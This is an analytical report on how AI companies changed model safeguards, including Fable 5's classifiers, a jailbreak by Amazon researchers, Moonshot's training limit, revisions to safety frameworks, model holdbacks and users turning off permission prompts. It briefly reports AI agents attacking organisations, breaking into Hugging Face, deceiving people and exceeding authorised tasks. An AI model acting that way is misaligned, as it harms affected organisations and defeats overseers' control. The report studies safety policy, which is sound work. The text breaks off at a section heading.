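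## Limits that AI companies built into released models and later changed

If refusing dangerous requests mainly loses a company sales, companies will probably relax their refusals after release, fastest where customers complain most. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented test of this prediction because the company published its reasons for each limit and revised several of the limits within five months.

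### What Claude Fable 5 would not answer

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave a small group of approved organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. The company thought the model too dangerous for general release without new limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons.

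The new limits were classifiers that watched for certain kinds of request. When a classifier fired, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5, and the user saw a notice. The launch announcement listed three areas:

- **Cybersecurity.** The classifiers covered offensive work in general, from scouting a network to exploiting a flaw in its software. In Anthropic's tests they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on such tasks.
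- **Biology and chemistry.** Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. Fable 5 passed most requests in both fields to Opus 4.8.
- **Distillation.** This means training another model on Claude's answers, which can reproduce its abilities without its safeguards.

Anthropic knew that the filters would catch many harmless requests, but it accepted overly broad limits so that it could release the model quickly. It later explained that waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Most customers therefore got the model sooner, but those with questions about biology or security could have harmless requests caught by the filters.

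The company's early figures showed diversions in fewer than 5% of sessions. The effect was uneven across users, since a novelist might never trigger a filter and a biologist might trigger one in nearly every session. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* called the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and cited its author's question "What is protein?" to Fable 5 as an example.

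A diverted user still got an answer, so the performance lost was the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on that question. That loss is probably small for a schoolchild asking about protein, but it would be much larger for a scientist designing a molecule.

### The restriction that users could not see

Anthropic described a fourth restriction only in the system card, not in the launch announcement. It applied to people using Fable 5 to develop frontier AI, for example by building systems that train a model across many machines or by designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer these users, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell them that it was limiting the answers.

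The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the original wording. Anthropic planned to change the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity while it ran, or apply a small amount of extra training. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction was that Fable 5 could speed up other developers whose systems might be as dangerous as Anthropic's but less well protected. Its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, but those terms would not stop the developers most willing to break them. The restriction also protected Anthropic from competitors, so it is weak evidence of how much revenue the company would give up for safety.

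Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. A researcher who gets a poor answer from a model that may be secretly restricted cannot tell whether the model is weak or the restriction caused it, and may publish a false comparison. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert agreed with Anthropic that few users would be affected, but he was concerned about the few who help others understand and adopt AI. Understanding AI reported that he called a model that gets less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned".

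Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Anthropic then began passing these requests to Opus 4.8 and telling users when it did so, as it did in the other three areas.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. In September, its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, still listed training infrastructure, chip design and some low-level programming for unusual chips among the diverted tasks. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

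Making the restriction visible may have weakened it a little, because a developer who sees a notice can reword the request or go to another company instead of possibly wasting weeks on bad advice. But Anthropic also warned that users might now see more false positives (harmless requests that set off a filter), which suggests that the visible version applies to more requests. Anthropic did not publish measurements of either effect.

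### A government order to suspend the model

Two days after the apology, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws that an attacker might use. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

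Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it replied that many users were already complaining that the safeguards were too broad. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

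Anthropic nevertheless made the cybersecurity filter stricter. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new filter, which stayed in place until September.

Anthropic tightened a limit and kept it tight for at least two months while customers complained. It was under unusual pressure, because the government could keep the model off the market. Annoying programmers with a stricter filter was much less harmful to its business than having no product to sell them. The episode is good evidence that a regulator can influence a company more than its customers do, but we can infer little from it about what Anthropic would have done by itself.

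### From June to November

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier first. It acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
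| 9 June, Fable 5 | Most requests diverted | Offensive work diverted, along with many harmless requests |
| 1 July, Fable 5 returns | No announced change | Stricter filter |
| August, Fable 5 | About 85% fewer diversions | No announced change |
| September, Fable 5.1 | August filter kept | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session |
| November, Fable 5.2 | About 40% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

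After the August change, people could use Fable 5 for help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. Anthropic still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. In September, Anthropic began letting users search for software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*.

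Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the November figures come from early testing. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, exploit writing and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points).

Multiplying the successive reductions gives only a rough total, because Anthropic measured them on different products. Of every 100 biology diversions at launch, about 15 would have remained in August and nine in November. Of every 100 cybersecurity interventions in the summer, 40 would have remained in September and 16 in November. The cybersecurity baseline was the stricter July filter, so part of the September reduction may have just undone July's tightening.

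Total blocks fell by about 55% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If nearly all blocks were for cybersecurity or biology, a 60% fall in cybersecurity blocks and a 40% fall in biology blocks imply that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. By then, programmers were probably triggering the filters far more often than biologists.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to help them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by AI agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%. The stricter safeguards therefore lowered the score by about five percentage points. Fable 5 had scored 42.0%, below the 52.3% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that safeguards probably lowered the scores of both Fable models, but it did not publish how much of Fable 5's shortfall they caused.

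### Better aim or less protection

A fall in the number of blocks can mean that a filter has become more accurate or that it lets more dangerous requests through. Suppose users send 10,000 questions about biology, ten of which are dangerous, and a company replaces its first filter with one of two others:

| Filter | Total blocked | Harmless questions blocked | Dangerous questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
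| Original | 2,000 | 1,990 | 10 of 10 |
| Retrained to tell the two apart | 300 | 290 | 10 of 10 |
| Original with a laxer threshold | 300 | 294 | 6 of 10 |

Both replacement filters cut blocks by 85% and would please customers equally. Dangerous requests are so rare that missing four of them hardly affects the total. An outsider can tell the filters apart only by knowing what share of dangerous test requests each one catches.

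The August change to the biology filter seems mostly to have made it more precise. Anthropic retrained the classifier instead of only moving its threshold, and the filter now allows requests that few people would consider dangerous, such as questions about symptoms. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could be used for good or harm. But it did not give a catch rate for either version in the announcement.

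Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its filters block on purpose. The margin makes Anthropic more confident that dangerous requests will not get through, and a user who finds a small gap in the filter is likely to reach only something harmless. Narrowing the margin therefore gives up some protection, unless the classifier has also become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones near the boundary.

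The September change to the cybersecurity filter was partly a decision to protect less. In June, Anthropic had deliberately blocked searching for vulnerabilities, which it classed as ambiguous because both defenders and attackers do it. By September it allowed this, and gave the change as part of the reason its safeguards blocked "60% fewer false positives". Those requests became false positives because Anthropic changed its mind about what the filter should catch. Much of what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do in June, with drastic consequences, was now an ordinary use of the product.

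There are good arguments for the change. Defenders need to find flaws in order to repair them, and weaker models could already find the ones in the Amazon report. But allowing a model to find flaws but not exploit them gives limited protection, because an attacker could find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and ask an unrestricted model to write the attack. Anthropic's tests showed that much weaker models could write the attack for one simple flaw. They may not be able to do so for difficult flaws, so the restriction gives more protection there.

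Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If robustness means how hard a filter is to bypass, this could be true even if the new filter covers much less.

The limit also depends on which model answers in Fable's place. At launch, biology requests went to Opus 4.8, and by August they went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 in biology, so the limit still restricts users. But each time the company switches to a better replacement, users whose requests are diverted may get more help, even if the classifier stays the same.

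OpenAI changed the rule itself in an earlier case. In February 2025 it revised its Model Spec, a document first published nine months earlier that sets out how its models should behave, to encourage thoughtful answers on politically and culturally sensitive subjects. It adopted the principle that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, but still ruled out such things as detailed instructions for building a bomb. The older caution had mostly affected people with sensitive but harmless questions, so the change gave up little protection against physical harm. Someone who thought chatbots should stay out of political arguments could still reasonably call it a loosening.

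### A limit built in by training

Anthropic can adjust its filters because it runs Fable on its own computers. Moonshot, a Chinese company, makes open-weight models, whose users can remove any filter. Refusals learned in training may also be unreliable. The agencies that tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks, according to TechInformed.

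Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, less able to hack by changing its training material. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed the material about hacking that it found in the text used in the middle stage of training and in the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. It kept the material on general programming.

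The company compared the model with a similar version trained without these measures. On its internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the unrestricted version scored 90.5% and the released one 81.0%, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports. The released model therefore failed twice as often, on 19% of the test instead of 9.5%, but it still did better than its predecessor.

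It is not surprising that so much of the ability remained, because hacking draws on skills any good programmer has, such as reading unfamiliar code and noticing mistakes, and Moonshot deliberately kept those skills. Removing more would probably have made the model worse at ordinary programming, which is what most customers want.

Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Whether the limit lasts after that depends on how hard it is for someone else to restore the missing ability. Undoing a refusal can be fairly cheap, because the knowledge is still in the model and only the refusal has to be removed. To undo Moonshot's limit, someone has to collect suitable material, build practice tasks and pay to train a model with about three trillion parameters. That would deter most individuals, but not a government or a well-funded company.

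The limit is weaker than this suggests for three reasons. An attacker needs to regain only 9.5 points, starting from a model that is already good at the task. The model can also take in about a million tokens at once, so a user might supply part of the missing knowledge through manuals and worked examples, without any training. Finally, only one group has to retrain the model successfully, because if it publishes the weights, everyone else can download them for free.

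Both of Moonshot's scores describe models as the company trained them, so they don't show how easily someone else could undo the limit. A direct test would give a team the public weights and a fixed budget, and measure how far the team could raise the 81% score. The budget matters because more people can afford to undo a limit for $1,000 than for $10 million.

Moonshot said only that it did not want to release open weights that would advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability. This limit depends on what other models can do, so Moonshot could let its next model hack better whenever its competitors' models improve and still keep its word. The company may also have been influenced by the Chinese government, which had proposed a week before the announcement to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software.

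The limit mainly disadvantages security staff who would have used the stronger model. Moonshot points out that open models help organisations examine and secure their own software. The company could publish another version if it decided the limit was too strict, but it cannot tighten the limit in copies people have already downloaded.

Companies can also combine a limit in training with a filter. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5 and still diverts suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, though less often than it does with Fable 5. Anyone who gets past the filter reaches a model with less training in hacking.

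### Which limits lasted

| Limit | Who bore most of the cost | How long the first form lasted | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable, AI development | AI developers and researchers | About a day | Made visible, still in force in September |
| Fable, biology | Patients, students and biologists | About two months, including 19 days offline | Made more accurate, with research still restricted |
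| Fable, cybersecurity | Programmers and security staff | Three days of use | Tightened, then narrowed |
| Fable, distillation | A few developers with custom software | About three months | Tightened |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking | Security staff | Since October | No announced change |

The distillation limit is the clearest case of Anthropic tightening a safeguard without being ordered to. People had extracted Claude's reasoning by editing its side of a conversation while keeping the record of its earlier reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new business accounts from doing this. It plans to apply the rule to every customer with future models, although this will break some customers' software.

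Anthropic also charges users for requests to Fable that a biology, distillation or AI-development filter stops before the model has written anything. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does not charge for requests that the cybersecurity filter stops at that point. Anthropic said in September that false positives were rarest in the categories it bills for.

On a cynical reading, Anthropic loosened the limits that annoyed its customers and kept or tightened the ones that hold back its competitors. The limits on distillation and AI development protect its business as well as the public. But if those two filters wrongly blocked fewer harmless requests, as Anthropic says, there was less reason to loosen them, and a company that cared only about safety might have made the same choices.

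The restriction on biology research is better evidence that Anthropic considered more than sales. Drug companies and laboratories are valuable customers, and Anthropic has said repeatedly that it wants to serve them. Yet five months after launch, Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks for the general public. The restriction costs Anthropic less because approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which lets it sell to many of the researchers it trusts while keeping the limit for everyone else.

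## Company promises to hold back models, and how they were revised

The filters on Fable 5 limited a model that Anthropic was already selling. AI companies have also published safety frameworks that state when they will not train or release a model at all. Such a promise is easy to keep while models are too weak to trigger it. Once models are strong enough, a company may lose months of sales and fall behind competitors if it keeps the promise, and it can also rewrite the promise.

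### Threshold, safeguard and promise

A framework of this kind has three parts. A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability that a future model might have. A required safeguard is the protection a model with that ability needs. The third part is the company's promise not to train or release such a model until the safeguard is in place.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk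 acceptable.

One threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is an AI's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards for it include filters on the model's answers, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. If tests showed that a new model crossed this threshold and the filters needed another three months of work, the original promise would require Anthropic to hold the model back for those three months, whatever its rivals did.

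A company can loosen its promise to hold back a model by raising the capability threshold, weakening the required safeguards or adding conditions. The promise can also fail with its wording unchanged if the company tests its models too rarely, or with too little effort, to notice that one has crossed the threshold.

### Who can change the promise

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has to publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect.

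The board can therefore lift the limit overnight, and the policy gives nobody outside the company a veto. The restraint is publicity, since staff, customers and critics will see the change and some may object or leave. An outside firm reviews the company's compliance about once a year, but it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

The chief executive and the officer also decide whether the risk from Anthropic's models is acceptable. The board and the Trust must approve that decision if it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

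Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in February 2024 a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company predicted that voluntary approaches would work only for a time, and that competitive pressure would take over as companies approached human-level AI.

### Three years of revisions

The table classifies the main changes to three companies' frameworks by how they affect the company's promises. The wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI brief that compares successive versions of the frameworks up to October 2025.

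| Company and date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | May lower safeguards because of a rival's conduct, no longer only in an "extreme emergency" | Looser |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full testing at least every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that significantly speeds up AI development | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adopting its own protocols "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones | Looser |
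| Anthropic, March 2025 | New threshold for AI that helps state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May "adjust accordingly" its safeguards if a rival's risky model lacks comparable ones | Looser |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Drops the February wording, but may lower security to suit what similar public models have | Slightly stricter |
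| Anthropic, February 2026 | "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally", of its strictest safeguards | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Public reports on risk every three to six months | Stricter |
| Anthropic, early April 2026 | States that it may pause even when the policy does not require it | Neutral |
| Anthropic, late April 2026 | The Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report | Stricter |
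| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI's help with research does not trigger the research threshold unless overall progress speeds up | Looser |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular staff | Looser |

The stricter changes mostly add a threshold or make the company disclose more. The looser ones mostly reduce what it has to do when a model reaches a threshold, or how often it has to check. The number of rows in each class is less informative, because the February 2026 change outweighs several of the others together.

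Some of Anthropic's 2024 changes followed small failures to comply. Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. The old policy also called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a threshold. Anthropic found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and the new policy no longer set a fixed size for it.

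Anthropic gave sensible reasons for both changes. Frequent deadlines had led to rushed testing, and nobody could yet measure the buffer reliably. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Still, in both cases it replaced a requirement it had found hard to meet with an easier one.

### Clauses about rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. At least six, including all three companies in the table, referred explicitly or implicitly to the risk their models add beyond the risk from competitors' models. Williams and colleagues call this marginal risk relative to competitors. Considering it can lead a company to lower its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

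OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the rival has such a model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's clause, in place until the 2026 rewrite, was easier to trigger because it applied even if the rival was only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. It also did not require Anthropic to stay safer than the rival, though Anthropic did promise to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

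The companies' reasons are similar. Anthropic argued that if a rival had already created the danger, Anthropic would add little to it. OpenAI wrote that a rival's unsafe model would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce risk. Google DeepMind argued that some protections benefit society only if the whole industry adopts them. None of them gave the disadvantage of falling behind as a reason, although Williams and colleagues suspect it matters.

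The argument is sound in a narrow case, where anyone can download a model that is as good at designing weapons as the company's own, and everyone who wants such a weapon knows this. The company's filter then prevents very little. But an attacker may not know about the other model, may find it hard to run, or may get further by using both. Williams and colleagues therefore doubt that total risk would stay the same, even for deliberate misuse.

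Overall risk is even less likely to stay the same for accidents, because they depend on how many people use a model. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and gives seriously harmful medical advice to one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people. A more careful company has 100 million users and a rate of one in a million, so it also harms 100 people. If the careful company lets its rate rise to one in 200,000, its chatbot is still twice as safe per user as its rival's, but it now harms 500 people, and the total for both companies rises from 200 to 600. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could rule out a change like this for the severe harms it covers, but only if the company estimated the effect correctly.

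The estimate would be hard to make. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. If a company can be unsure about its own model after months of testing, it is unlikely to be certain about a competitor's, especially when competitors keep many of their safeguards secret.

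Repeated use of such clauses compounds the risk. If ten companies in turn each accept a change that raises total risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%, although each could truthfully call its own contribution small. A single careless company could also set the standard for everyone else. Williams and colleagues point out that in aviation, no regulator would let a company cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

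These clauses loosen the promise without changing the safeguards. Williams and colleagues give no example of a company using such a clause, so the evidence so far is only of companies preparing to loosen their safeguards.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the unconditional promise with a list of safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do, and a second list of safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs but will not promise to adopt alone.

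The gap between the lists is small for the weapons threshold that current models have reached. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the existing protections, and expects them to meet the standard it recommends for the industry. The gap is much wider for AI that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system have a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security projects, log all important development work, test the model's behaviour and publish the findings, but it could do all of this without meeting the recommendation.

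Anthropic's reason is that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. In race models, the same reasoning explains why a company is reluctant to slow down alone. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to pause while its rivals continued.

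*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite posted on the same day, argues that the promise was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is an accurate reading of the text, but a promise that lapses when rivals don't match it offers the least protection in a close race with a careless competitor, when the public would most want it.

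The new policy does contain some promises to delay. They apply to what it calls highly capable models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **All competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good.

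thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that nothing in the new version is a commitment. That goes too far, since both of these are commitments with stated conditions. But the conditions exclude the most expensive cases. A company with a long lead can afford to wait, and in the second case its rivals have had to pay for safety too. Anthropic will seldom have a long lead, given how close together the American companies are.

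Amodei has since made a broader promise, writing in November that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise has no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would trigger it. He has also asked for a law to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would be close to the rule Anthropic dropped in February, but would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

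### Models that companies held back

Although the promises became weaker, companies did sometimes hold back.

| What the company held back | For how long | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | A few days | A slightly earlier launch |
| Anthropic: release of Mythos, February to June 2026 | About four months | Much of a lead of several months, by its own account |
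| Anthropic: risky training exercises, summer 2026 | Several weeks | No published estimate |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release cancelled, with a later model out in November | A launch planned for October |
| Anthropic: start of training for its next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Part of its position in the race |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models, November 2026 | Until filters against misuse improve | Sales, by its own account |

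The first case happened while the original promise was in force. Safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were about to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Amodei ordered further tests and later called the delay painful. After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. The promise worked as intended, but the delay lasted only days because the test results were good.

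Anthropic gave up more by holding back Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the decision had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Most of that delay came after the February rewrite, when the company was no longer bound by an unconditional promise. Its leaders were willing to accept a large loss without one, though the estimate of that loss is their own.

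The summer pauses followed attacks by AI agents on real organisations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended the riskier training exercises for several weeks, and that OpenAI also paused some work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions.

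OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a company giving up a product it was about to sell. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the decision followed internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the decision among a series of incidents that began in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into another company, Hugging Face.

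That history gave OpenAI a selfish reason for caution. Another attack by one of its agents could have brought lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, and an assistant that ignores its instructions is also a worse product. In the earlier calculation's terms, OpenAI would have borne a large share *s* of the harm. The decision is good evidence that a company will withhold a finished model when it expects to suffer from releasing it. It is weaker evidence that a company will do so when the harm would fall mainly on other people.

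### Six weeks for Anthropic, two or three days for everyone else

Amodei announced both of Anthropic's latest measures on 30 November. The six-week delay moves the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. No incident or test result forced the decision. Anthropic is using the time to set up computing systems that better protect the model from theft. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

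The benefit to the rest of the world may be small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. This is probably because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and all of its rivals' work continue in the meantime. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a model of how fast AI will advance, but a single late start could do much more only if it slowed the whole field.

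Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The delay is longer than 14 days probably because the wait applies to every new model. It is still short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise lame.

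A delay that barely slows the field as a whole can still set Anthropic back. A company with a three-month lead that starts six weeks late could lose half of it. But if the company uses those six weeks to improve its security, and this prevents someone from stealing the next model, the delay will have been worthwhile even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same date.

Even so, the cost of the delay seems to have been bearable. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, so it had new products to sell. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. The rise overstates investors' approval, because an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which, Tech Trenches notes, forced index funds to buy it. But investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss.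 They may have already known about it, since Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus in October.

The pause on general releases could become more expensive because it has no end date and affects models Anthropic could otherwise sell. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic has not published how much revenue it expects to lose.

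### Whether the promises broke when they became costly

In these cases, companies amended their promises, and several of the amendments came shortly before or after a requirement began to matter. None of the cases shows a company admitting that a model had crossed a threshold and releasing it without the required safeguard.

| Change to Anthropic's policy | What happened around the same time |
|---|---|
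| October 2024: longer interval between tests | The company had just missed the old deadline by three days |
| May 2025: sophisticated insiders excluded from the security standard | Eight days later it released Opus 4, the first model under that standard |
| February 2026: unconditional promise withdrawn | Two weeks earlier it had written that ruling out a research threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" |

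One would expect this timing if companies weaken their promises as they become harder to keep, but it also has an innocent explanation. People often discover what is wrong with a rule only when they are about to apply it, so even a sincere company would make many of its changes then. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic made a reasonable argument about one threat. It said that the danger from weapons advice came from large numbers of people getting round its filters, and hardly at all from a few employees who might steal the model.

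A company that was only correcting errors should sometimes find, just before a deadline, that a safeguard was too weak. Instead, all three of these changes made the company's task easier. Three changes at one company are too few to settle the matter, but they make it more likely that the less flattering explanation is at least part of the truth. The February rewrite also fits the 2024 prediction that competition would eventually overcome voluntary promises, since Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason.

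The record of restraint is harder to interpret. Two of the six cases lasted a few days or an unknown but limited number of weeks, and OpenAI had another model on sale within about two months of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Only the Mythos delay clearly lost its company a large part of its lead. The list also overrepresents restraint, because companies publicise their caution more readily than a decision to release a model on time despite doubts about it.

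Promises about openness may be weakening in a similar way. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. By December thezvi judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were both doing good things but had not delivered full access, because they had trade secrets to protect. Evaluators have still seen a good deal. One of them, METR, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

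That estimate suggests that a harder test of Anthropic's promises is getting closer. Under the July policy, a model crosses the research threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR measured a narrower set of abilities against a different baseline, so its figure does not establish that Anthropic has reached the threshold. Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold and the two conditions about competitors are met. If it decides that the threshold is met, it must seek outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, and it must also delay if either condition applies.

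## How often outside developers and users switch AI safeguards off

People can loosen a limit on their own computer in seconds, while a company that wants to loosen its own safety policy usually has to get approval and publish the change. By mid-2026, about a quarter of Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts switched off. People have also published thousands of open-weight models with the refusals removed, though these make up at most about 1% of publicly shared models.

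### What a permission prompt asks

When a coding agent needs permission for an action, it stops and shows the user the proposed command. The user can allow it, refuse it, or turn off future permission requests for that kind of command.

The right answer is not always obvious from the text. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' mistakes includes a case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted lines of work from a shared server. The command for deleting them looks much like the harmless one that tidies a single user's copy.

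OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for approval less often because it needs approval only for actions outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can act freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 720 would have needed a person's approval. At that rate, an agent that takes 300 actions in an afternoon would stop for approval about 22 times.

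### Sessions without approval

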